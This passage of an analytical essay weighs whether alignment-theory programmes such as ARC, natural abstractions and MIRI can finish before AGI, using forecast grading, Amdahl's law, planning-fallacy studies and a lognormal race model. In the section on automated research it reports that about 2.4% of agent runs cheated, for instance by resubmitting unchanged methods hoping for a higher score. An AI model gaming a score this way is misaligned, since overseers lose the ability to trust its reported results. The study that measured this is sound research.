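of the cases where both bets pay off. If the second bet has a 15% chance, the figure is about 70%. Nobody can tell from his published odds whether he is more worried about the mathematics or the deadline.

His most useful forecast is that, if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6-12 months. He wrote this no earlier than July 2026, so the 12 months should end in the second half of 2027.

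| Made | Claim | Due | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2022 | Significant progress on formalising explanations and on checking causes | Mid-2023 | Apparently missed |
| Reported in 2025 | 10-20% chance that the ambitious plans succeed | No date | Open; second-hand |
| 2025 | Publication of new estimation results "in the coming months" | About 2026 | Met for random problems; the trained case was unfinished |
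| 2026 | About 10% for the most ambitious goals in time | Arrival of broadly superhuman AI | Open |
| 2026 | If ARC fails, a significant chance of knowing within 6-12 months | During 2027 | Open |

Failure would do little to settle the disagreement between Christiano and Matolcsi, since both expect it. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand would raise their confidence in Matolcsi's view only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%.

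### Can ARC miss its new target?

Neyman wrote that in 2025 ARC was making progress at the fastest pace he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He credited the change of target, and admitted that before it ARC had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". The lack of a benchmark undermines any earlier impression of steady progress, including ARC's own, but it was also a good reason to change the target.

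The change has made ARC much easier to grade in one respect, because anyone can compare an estimator's error with that of sampling using the same amount of compute. ARC has published its code, and it reported the failure at eight layers itself. Since the 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC can also no longer excuse a failure to explain a purely computational system by calling the system's behaviour an empirical regularity.

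The new target also drew on earlier work. Christiano and his colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in an appendix to their 2022 paper, about three and a half years before ARC showed that it beats sampling on random networks. This supports the view that ARC was adapting rather than starting again. It also shows how slowly such ideas mature, since the method doesn't yet work well on trained networks.

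The matching sampling principle is harder to refute than its individual cases. Because the principle is that a suitable estimator *exists* for every architecture, a failed attempt shows only that nobody has found the estimator yet. "Mechanistic" is also undefined, which leaves more room for argument. ARC's older belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a fairly simple explanation has the same weakness. Matolcsi's example is the Hadamard conjecture, a claim about grids of 1s and −1s that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect to be true. Nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it, which more or less committed ARC to thinking that the conjecture is false or that the argument has yet to be found.

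Changing targets also distorts the record if people stop counting the old ones. Suppose a group tries five targets in turn, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that it can report at least one success is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

even though it should expect four of the five to fail. The fair way to grade a replaced target is as undelivered, however good the reason for replacing it. By that rule ARC has not delivered a solution to ELK, a formal language for heuristic arguments or a working form of anomaly detection. In the second half of 2024 it was also trying to explain networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list, and no such explanation appears among the results it announced in 2025. It has delivered estimators for random networks, which is a solid result on the easiest version of the problem.

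Results on trained networks will show whether ARC can be judged to have missed its current target. Winer and Christiano have both written down in advance what would count as bad news. For Winer, it would be a continued lack of good toy examples. If ARC has no method for trained networks by the end of 2027 and adopts another target, outsiders should record this one as a miss too.

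## Whether AI systems can shorten the remaining theoretical work

Wentworth based his eight-year schedule on how fast he felt he was moving in 2021, before AI systems could settle open mathematical problems on their own. By the autumn of 2026, some systems were doing so within hours. A forecast that assumes the 2021 pace may therefore put the payoff too late, by an amount that depends on which parts of the work AI speeds up.

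Theoretical work of this kind has roughly four parts: choosing concepts, stating conjectures about them, proving or refuting the conjectures, and checking whether the results apply to real neural networks. In the natural abstractions programme, natural latents are the main concept, the link between their stochastic and deterministic versions was a conjecture, and the image editor was a check on a real network. Researchers go through these parts repeatedly, because a failed proof or experiment often makes them return to their definitions.

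### What faster proofs would save

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job. If a part takes a share p of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Suppose proving takes 40% of a theorist's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole then speeds up by

1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6 times.

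A programme that needed 15 more years at the old pace would now need 9.6. Further improvements in provers would add little, because even if every proof were instant, the speedup would be 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 and the programme would still need nine years.

Wentworth and Lorell thought in 2024 that they had to become 3-4 times as productive. Tenfold faster proofs would achieve that on their own only if proving took up 74-83% of the pair's time. The 40% share is only an illustration, and the true share surely varies. It can stay high for months, since a single proof took up most of four months for the pair in 2025.

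### Proofs and counterexamples

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

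About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counted differently or at a different date. Results without a Lean proof need human checking. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

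OpenAI chose which problems to pose and which results to publish, so dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't show that the model can settle about 9% of open problems. Sutherland has asked the company to release the failures too.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a cleaner measurement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose 68 important and difficult problems left by Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

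With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total, two of them by disproof. The successful attempts cost only $47 to $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra solved two of the five problems at every attempt and the other three at four attempts out of ten, while another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. A theorist who gives such a system a conjecture is therefore likely to get either a quick answer or none, and won't know beforehand which.

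These figures were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. That count includes solutions by anybody at any cost, so it isn't a score for any one model, but it suggests that September's 3% was a poor guide to what the best systems could do with more resources.

Formal checking has sped up too. Quanta reports that in September Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising another famous proof.

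Wentworth and Lorell's first proof in 2025 relied on a false lemma, and an attempt to prove that lemma in Lean would probably have exposed the problem before they published. Formalising can be laborious when a proof relies on deep results that nobody has yet put into Lean. For example, an 18-page solution to another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of code. The mathematics of natural latents is mostly elementary information theory, so it should be much easier to formalise.

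Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between OpenAI's paper on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and the Lean proof released with it. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but not in the way the paper describes. For the Erdős problems, Bloom could compare each AI-written statement with a well-known original. A new definition of agency or abstraction has no such original, so its author has to judge whether the formal version captures the idea.

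### What the programmes have gained so far

Some agent foundations researchers already get this kind of help. Kosoy and Pathak credit Astra with the lower regret of their second bandit algorithm. The time saved is hard to estimate because nobody knows how long they would have taken to find the improvement themselves.

Language models also helped with both of Wentworth and Lorell's prize problems and with the narrower lemma that still holds despite the mistake in their theory, but Wentworth gave no figure for the time saved.

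The search for new estimators may be the part of ARC's remaining work where AI could help next. ARC's Michael Winer calls this search "extremely parallelizable", and would happily give one academic the extension to transformers and another the case of Turing machines. If ARC could give these tasks to outsiders with little preparation, it could probably give them to an AI, especially since anyone can measure an estimator's error.

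Other parts of the agenda are less ready. In a few months, ARC turned the problem of handling realistic inputs, which it hadn't known how to approach, into a set of bounded technical questions, but these still require too much background to hand out. For anomaly detection, ARC still has no conjecture to prove. Wentworth's question about box-and-line diagrams has a similar gap. If the diagrams can't represent every high-level description, he needs to know what can, and a theorem prover can't start until somebody proposes an answer.

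AI may also be able to state conjectures. Some of the questions in OpenAI's release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them and suggested that the model had generated the problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, finding a new question in an established field is easier than finding the first good question in a field with no agreed definitions.

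### Experiments on neural networks

Evidence on the remaining part of the work, testing ideas on real networks, is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to mitigate ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery, with five agents working on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score.

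The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, and they took the geometric mean of these results. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero, even if it closed 80% of the gap on the others. For all ten faults, the top method also improved on the untrained model in a test that the agents never saw.

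Twenty-eight alignment researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and let another 30 choose their own direction. The human guidance did not help, which is the most direct evidence against the view that people must steer the research, though the benchmarks already defined success. Even with success defined in advance, about 2.4% of 1,601 runs involved cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Chen and colleagues contrast their task with ones that are hard to supervise, such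 as eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC started with.

Agents have done much worse on tasks without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' original authors rejected the agents' work.

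Two papers are a tiny sample, since agents that succeeded half the time would still fail both 25% of the time. The study also came out in July, before the autumn's mathematical results. But its findings are consistent with Wentworth's experience in 2026 that AI was much better at coding than at research judgement. AI might have built his image editor in weeks rather than months, but faster coding would not obviously have made the editor's failure more informative.

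### Is human understanding the bottleneck?

John Wentworth said in December 2025 that if AGI is coming soon, he and Lorell will have to hand some work to AI. He added that they will "probably end up mostly bottlenecked on humans' understanding", because somebody has to tell actual progress from slop (plausible rubbish).

Lean has weakened this argument where the rubbish is a false proof, but not where it is a true theorem that nobody learns from. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in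 it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read, which passed 250,000 pages and which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all.

How much this matters to agent foundations depends on what a researcher wants from the work. A proof nobody understands is nearly useless for deconfusion, which is supposed to improve how people think. Kosoy hopes instead for guarantees, such as a theorem that a certain design is aligned under certain assumptions. People would need to understand the design, the assumptions and what the theorem means by "aligned", but they could leave the proof to a machine. So Wentworth's bottleneck should constrain her programme less than his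 own. It would still apply to hers, because a valid theorem could be dangerous to rely on if one of its assumptions were mistaken.

The opposing view is that faster proofs and refutations also help researchers choose better concepts. The history of natural abstractions gives this some support, since natural latents appeared within a year of Soares's counterexample about infinite lists. A researcher who can get a counterexample overnight can discard a bad definition before building months of work on it. ARC's experience also supports this view. Winer writes that progress on concrete problems clarified the larger picture, which led to further technical progress, and that ARC still learns something important from each new kind of network it tackles.

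AI may also help by finding existing concepts. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Finding such ideas could be very useful to a small field like agent foundations, even though some people saw the earlier papers as a sign that Astra's result was less original than it had seemed. The field's ideas sometimes already exist elsewhere, as Kosoy's updating rule did in economics.

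The opposing view seems right about refutation, but it doesn't remove Wentworth's bottleneck. A counterexample shows that a definition fails, but not what should replace it, and somebody still has to notice when a definition is consistent and fruitful but about the wrong thing. Amdahl's law gives a sense of how much this bottleneck could limit the overall speed-up. Suppose that choosing concepts takes 30% of the time, stating conjectures 10%, proving 40% and checking on networks 20%. These shares and the speed-ups in the table are invented.

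| Assumption | Overall speed-up | A 15-year programme takes |
|---|---|---|
| Proving is 10 times faster | 1.6 | 9.6 years |
| The same, but understanding the AI's proofs takes a quarter of the time that proving used to | 1.4 | 11.1 years |
| Proving is 10 times faster and checking on networks 3 times faster | 2.0 | 7.6 years |
| The same, and half the time spent choosing concepts was really spent waiting for proofs, so it also shrinks tenfold | 2.7 | 5.6 years |

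The last row is roughly what the opposing view implies, and it still falls short of the 3-4 times speedup that Wentworth and Lorell wanted. They would reach that if AI also made the rest of their conceptual work about twice as fast, but there is little evidence for this from 2026. Kosoy's programme probably has the most to gain soon, because it has a long list of well-defined problems, and ARC's work on estimators is in a similar position. But a faster programme isn't necessarily more likely to finish in time, since the same AI systems may also bring AGI closer.

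## How much to discount the forecasts

Anyone relying on a payoff forecast has to guess how late the result will be and whether it will come at all. The programmes' own records are of limited help because so few of their forecasts have come due. Other kinds of project have much longer records, but it isn't obvious that any of them resembles the search for a theory of agents.

### The four programmes compared

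| Programme | Dates for results | Odds of success | Theory ahead of practice | Changes of target | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Several, from six months to eight years | Better than even in 2021; odds of any good outcome below even since 2024 | Theorems, but no working tool | One in 2022, from human values to whatever target an AI represents naturally | The late demonstration and the image editor |
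| Learning-theoretic agenda | None | None in numbers | Regret bounds for simple problems; the alignment protocol was still informal in 2023 | Few | A false conjecture |
| MIRI | None, only yearly progress scores until 2018 | None in numbers | Logical induction, but no usable algorithm | New directions in 2017, policy in 2024 | The secret project, in 2020 |
| ARC | Six months for two steps; 6-12 months to notice a failure | About 10% for its most ambitious goals | Estimators that work on random networks | Several | Individual experiments |

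Wentworth has the worst record on dates mainly because he gave the most. Kosoy has missed none because she set none, so a reader who only counted misses would trust her schedule without knowing what it was.

All four programmes have ideas that nobody can yet apply reliably to a large trained network. This is a reason to discount forecasts of tools more heavily than forecasts of theorems, although Wentworth's core theory is also late. ARC comes closest to an exception, because its estimators run and have beaten sampling on random networks.

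Changing targets, as ARC did, probably distorts the record more than failing openly, as MIRI did, because the old forecasts tend to lapse before anyone checks them.

### One graded forecast

Across the four programmes, only one forecast about the research itself has come due and can more or less be graded. Wentworth gave a 40% chance that the field would converge on the internal language of neural networks, which earned him a Brier score of 0.16. MIRI made 20 yearly predictions of its own progress, but it gave no probabilities and graded the predictions itself.

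A score of 0.16 is almost no evidence of whether Wentworth is well calibrated, that is, whether events he gives 40% happen about 40% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 40% will score 0.16 six times out of ten and 0.36 the other four, for an average of 0.24. Wentworth beat that average only because the more likely outcome happened.

The miss doesn't show much overconfidence either. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Wentworth is calibrated or that he is so optimistic that his 40% events happen only 10% of the time. The event had a 60% chance of not happening in the first case and a 90% chance in the second. After the miss, the probability that he is too optimistic rises from 50% to

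0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

Twenty independent forecasts at 40% would give a reader much more evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer of them come true less than 2% of the time. At the current rate of one graded forecast in about five years, collecting twenty would take about a century. Readers therefore have to look at other people's projects to judge how much to discount these forecasts.

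### How late ordinary projects run

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) is the best-known evidence. In it, 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses predicted when they would hand them in. Those who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Another four had still not finished two semesters later, so the average delay for the whole group was longer. Only 29.7% of the students met their own best estimate, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case where everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

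Buehler and colleagues then tested whether people are more careful when they know that someone will check their predictions. They told some students that the study was about the accuracy of predictions and others only that it was about student activities, and both groups were equally optimistic. On average, students were 74% sure of meeting their predictions for academic tasks, and they met 37% of them. So a forecast may be just as optimistic when a researcher publishes it and promises to grade it later, as Wentworth does, although any error will be easier to see.

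In another study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% about what might go wrong and 7% about their past experience. When the researchers had students connect relevant past experience to the new prediction, the optimism disappeared. Wentworth could try the same with his own record, though it gives no single correction, because his algorithms for extracting abstractions have taken at least eight times as long as he allowed and his core theory at least a third longer than he allowed.

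These studies don't justify dismissing forecasts. The students' predictions correlated with their actual finishing times at 0.77, so those who expected to take longer usually did. If theorists are similar, their forecasts may be a decent guide to which parts of the work will take longest, even if every date is too early. Buehler and colleagues also found that people *over*estimate how long somebody else will take, so an outsider who has just learned about the planning fallacy could easily discount a theorist's forecast too much.

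Taken at face value, the thesis students' ratio of 55.5/33.9 ≈ 1.64 would stretch Wentworth's eight-year plan to about 13 years, or around the start of 2035. The bias isn't limited to students or essays. *Backward planning*, a later paper on it, also cites studies of personal and work-related tasks. But a student knows what a thesis looks like, and thousands of others have written one, while no one has yet produced a theory of agency or knows what one would look like.

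### Forecasting from a reference class

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), he explains that the forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within that distribution, without trying to imagine what will go wrong this time.

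Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that fits this field uncomfortably well. Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a curriculum for a new school subject, and its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. A colleague asked one member, a curriculum expert, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert realised that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought their team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

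The team took between 3.2 and 5.3 times as long as its members had predicted. At that rate, an eight-year plan would take 26 to 43 years. The expert knew all the relevant facts when he wrote down his own estimate, but he hadn't thought of them as relevant.

Construction delays are better documented. *Reference class forecasting* (2025), a review of 61 articles on the method by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, cites average time overruns of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power. The last figure would stretch eight years to almost 14, close to the answer from the student theses. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because floods or unpaid contractors can delay a dam, but its engineers know it can be built, whereas agent foundations researchers may be working on problems that have no solution.

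Cantarelli and colleagues also report serious disagreement about the method. Some researchers blame overruns on error and complexity, not optimism, and a few have found estimators who were too pessimistic. One of the reviewed studies found that the method outperformed other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Because nobody has built a fusion power plant, one group that wanted to estimate the cost of such plants recommended comparing them with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Agent foundations needs a similar comparison class, chosen by how new the work is rather than by its subject.

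### Do mathematical conjectures make a better class?

Mathematics is the obvious candidate. Asya Bergal of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes one attempt to use it in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020). The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimated what fraction were still open after any given number of years. The result was close to an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, the chance that someone settles a given conjecture within eight years is

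1 − 2^(−8/117) ≈ 4.6%.

An exponential curve also implies that a conjecture open for 50 years is no more likely to be settled next year than one open for a year. In 2022, Wentworth wrote that his eight-year estimate was now down to seven because a year had passed. Subtracting the year makes sense for work that progresses steadily, such as building a house. But if a theory depends on an insight that might come at any time, a year without the insight leaves the expected wait unchanged.

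The figure of 117 years is surely too long for most of the conjectures in this field. Bergal warns that the typical wait may look longer than it is because people remember conjectures that were hard, or shorter because they forget old ones that nobody solved. Wentworth and Lorell's question about stochastic and deterministic latents, which hardly anyone outside the field had heard of, was open for about 16 months before the current proof appeared. Theorists in this field can also replace a conjecture that is too hard, whereas someone trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis can't substitute another result.

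The data also predate AI systems that can do research mathematics. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". A half-life calculated in 2020 may no longer apply even to famous conjectures.

In one respect, though, the conjectures are too easy a comparison, because we measure the time to solve them from when somebody states the problem, and much of the work in agent foundations comes before that. An article in Physics World points out that posing problems takes a broader range of skills than solving them, and that solving them sometimes requires new structures, as it did for Andrew Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem. A fair reference class would be attempts to found a new mathematical theory, including the failed ones, but it is hard to assemble because people mostly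 forget the failures.

The curriculum story therefore seems the best guide to open-ended theory, although it is a single anecdote. Its numbers don't transfer, but the kinds of problem it shows do. The work took several times longer than the team expected, many similar teams never finished, and the finished product went unused. Multiplying a theorist's time estimate by the thesis figure of 1.64 corrects only for the delay. The thesis figure is probably good enough for a well-defined task, such as extending a known bound to a new case. For a whole programme, doubling the time looks like a minimum, and Wentworth and Lorell's own estimate of how far behind they were suggests that three or four times is quite possible.

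### Reframings take serial time

Nate Soares gives a reason for long delays that none of these classes captures well. In his post on differential technological development, he argues that technical fields often form around slightly wrong concepts. One generation develops tools based on those concepts, and the next learns the tools while still young enough to look for a better way of seeing the problem, then rebuilds the field around it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, Soares thinks five years would hardly be enough, however large and important the field had become.

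In his toy example, part of the research takes 25 years because each step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it lets people finish 900 researcher-years of other work. He thought 25 years was rather fast for that kind of iteration.

Adding up the median times of the stages in such a sequence underestimates the median total. Suppose a field needs three reframings, one after another, each with a median of five years and a two-thirds chance of taking between half and twice that long. The median for all three together is about 17 years, not 15, because each stage can finish at most five years early but can overrun by ten or more.

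The recent record suggests that reframings don't always need a new generation of researchers. ARC went from eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic arguments and then to the matching sampling principle in about four years, with some of the same people involved throughout. Wentworth moved from infinite systems to natural latents in about two years. However, these may be smaller changes than Soares has in mind. New people don't guarantee a new framing either. By Garrabrant's account, MIRI replaced nearly all its agent foundations researchers twice and still aimed at roughly the same thing. We can't infer much from these cases about how many more reframings the field needs.

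### A model of the race

A simple model combines these delays with uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. In this model, A is the time until AGI arrives, R is the time until the research becomes useful, and both are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution. This is a reasonable first guess for a duration, which can't be negative and is more likely to overrun by ten years than to finish ten years early. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also describes a skewed distribution for one AI milestone, partly because it expects growth in computing power and labour to slow later.

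Let mA and mP be the medians of A and R, and let σA and σP measure the spread of each on the logarithmic scale. If the two times are independent, then ln R − ln A is also normal, with mean ln(mP/mA) and variance σA² + σP². The research wins the race when this difference is negative, so

P(R < A) = Φ( ln(mA/mP) / √(σA² + σP²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

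Setting both spreads to 0.7 gives each time about a two-thirds chance of falling between half and twice its median, because e^0.7 ≈ 2. That value is a judgement and not a measurement. For the medians, take the middle of Wentworth's 2021 range for AGI, 12.5 years, and his private schedule of eight years. Then

ln(12.5/8) / √(0.49 + 0.49) ≈ 0.45, and Φ(0.45) ≈ 67%.

If the research takes twice as long as he expected, the figure falls from 67% to 40%. If AGI also arrives in 5 years instead of 12.5, it falls to 12%. Neither assumption is extreme by the standards of the past few years. The thesis students' correction alone, which makes the payoff time 13.1 years, lowers the figure from 67% to 48%.

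This is only the chance that the theory is finished first, in a world where someone does finish it. It still has to work on real systems, and AI developers have to use it. Suppose, borrowing from the curriculum story, that 60% of such programmes ever produce a working theory, and suppose that developers would adopt half of those. The three figures become

67% × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 20%, 40% × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 12%, and 12% × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 4%.

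Some forecasts already include this discount, so applying it again would count it twice. Christiano's 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals allows for the possibility that the mathematics doesn't work out. Wentworth's better-than-even odds in 2021 were also for the whole plan. If the model is about right and he accepted both his medians, he must have thought that a theory finished in time had at least a 74% chance of doing its job (0.5/0.67 ≈ 0.74). That seems high for a theory nobody had yet written down.

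Under the formula, a programme has an even chance of paying off first if its median payoff date is the same as the median arrival date. For a 90% chance, the median arrival date has to be about 3.6 times as far away as the median payoff date. If the median arrival date is ten years away, a realistic median estimate for the programme's payoff has to be less than three years.

### Early and late arrival forecasts

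Forecasters currently disagree about arrival by more than 20 years, partly because they are forecasting different things.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is at the early end of the forecasts. Over about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues define this as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In a later update, AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

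In July 2026, the dates predicted on the forecasting website Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is at the late end of the forecasts. It gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that was 80%.

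The table counts from October 2026 and keeps both spreads at 0.7. Wentworth's eight-year plan would have about 3 years left if it were on schedule, 11 if it took twice as long as planned, and 27 if it took four times as long.

| Arrival forecast | Years away | Plan on schedule | Twice as long | Four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), automated coder | 1.75 | 29% | 3% | Under 1% |
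| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 1.9 | 32% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 6 | 76% | 27% | 6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 21 | 98% | 74% | 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 24 | 98% | 78% | 45% |

These are the chances of finishing before AGI arrives, and they don't account for whether the theory works or gets used. They depend at least as much on which AGI forecast is used as on how late the research runs. Someone who accepts the late forecasts can expect the plan to take four times as long as Wentworth thought and still give it a fair chance, while a reader who expects AGI in 2028 should be pessimistic even if the plan is exactly on time. The size of the discount matters most to readers who expect AGI in the early 2030s.

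The first two rows are probably too harsh, because an automated coder or a weakly general AI may not be powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible. If that point comes two years after the automated coder, the first row becomes 59%, 14% and 2%. The last two rows may be too generous. The Forecasting Research Institute warned in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 would raise the late figures a little.

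A median that moves by a year and a half in three months is also an unreliable deadline to plan around. Wentworth's 18-24 month fallback would already have been due under Kokotajlo's forecast, but would be four years away under Metaculus's harder question.

### Where the model is weak

The two times are not really independent. If AI progress is fast, AGI comes sooner, and AI systems that can prove theorems also become available to theorists sooner. A positive correlation ρ between the logarithms changes the variance of the difference to

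σA² + σP² − 2ρσAσP.

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the three original figures of 67%, 40% and 12% become 74%, 36% and 5%. Correlation raises the odds for a programme already likely to win the race and lowers them for one likely to lose, because it makes a reversal less likely.

A correlation can't capture some kinds of dependence. A successful theory might help people build powerful AI, which was one of MIRI's reasons for secrecy. Governments might delay AGI without affecting the research. Part of the research might also have to wait until there are AI systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to test the theory on. In that case R could never be much smaller than A, and a distant arrival date would help less than the table suggests.

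The choice of distribution matters too, mainly for the unlikely outcomes. If both times are exponential, like the conjectures, the formula is simply

P(R < A) = mA / (mA + mP),

which gives 61%, 44% and 24% for the same three cases. The first two answers barely change, but the last one doubles. Nobody knows the right shape, so a figure like 12% is best read as "unlikely, perhaps one chance in four to one in ten".

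The model also treats an unfinished theory as worthless. Wentworth expected the core theory to take three of the eight years. If the whole plan takes twice as long, the core theory has a median of six years, and with AGI five years away it has a 43% chance of being ready in time, compared with 12% for the whole plan. Suppose the core theory alone has a fifth of the value of the finished plan. The expected value, as a share of that of certain success, is then

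12% + 0.2 × (43% − 12%) ≈ 18%.

This is a real improvement, though the whole calculation depends on the guess of a fifth. The image editor, the only trial so far of rushing the theory into use, would support a lower number. But MIRI's early work has already changed how other researchers think about agents, and that benefit remains even if the research is never finished.

### Candour, small teams and incentives

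Wentworth and ARC both describe their own failed experiments, and Wentworth lowered his odds when the field didn't develop as he had hoped. These are reasons to discount their forecasts less than the reference classes suggest, because readers can learn from such reports what causes the delays and correct the next forecast. But the student experiments suggest that the forecasters themselves may remain just as optimistic.

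The teams are also tiny. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers work on the topic. Slow progress by so few people is weak evidence that the problem is very hard, and a programme of that size could grow several times over at little cost. How much the extra people would help depends on how well researchers "stack", which Soares and Kosoy dispute. Small teams also have less predictable schedules. Wentworth lost much of a year's progress on his plan to a few conferences and a badly chosen side project, whereas a larger group would have had somebody else to carry on.

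Self-grading is a reason to discount the forecasts more. Outsiders have checked some of the theorems, and in one case found the mistake, but nearly all judgements about the pace of the work come from the people doing it. MIRI's reports of steady progress on its secret project are a reason to distrust such judgements. When a researcher's own impression is the only evidence that a programme is on schedule, a sceptical reader should probably ignore it and rely on the reference class instead.

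Fundraising is another reason to doubt the forecasts. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, which is self-deception, from strategic misrepresentation, which is deliberately overstating benefits to win approval and money. He expects misrepresentation wherever groups compete for scarce funds, as alignment researchers do. Nothing in the record shows that any of these four programmes did this, and MIRI's announcement of failure is some evidence that MIRI didn't. Honest optimists can improve their forecasts by looking at past projects, but forecasts deliberately inflated for donors need independent reviewers, and these programmes have few.

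Some incentives also favour pessimism. MIRI now campaigns for a halt to AI development, and its case is stronger if technical research is hopeless. Its pessimism about agent foundations may be sincere, and its staff know the subject well. That pessimism still warrants a discount for the same reason a theorist's optimism does, though perhaps a smaller one, since MIRI spent years on the research before giving up.

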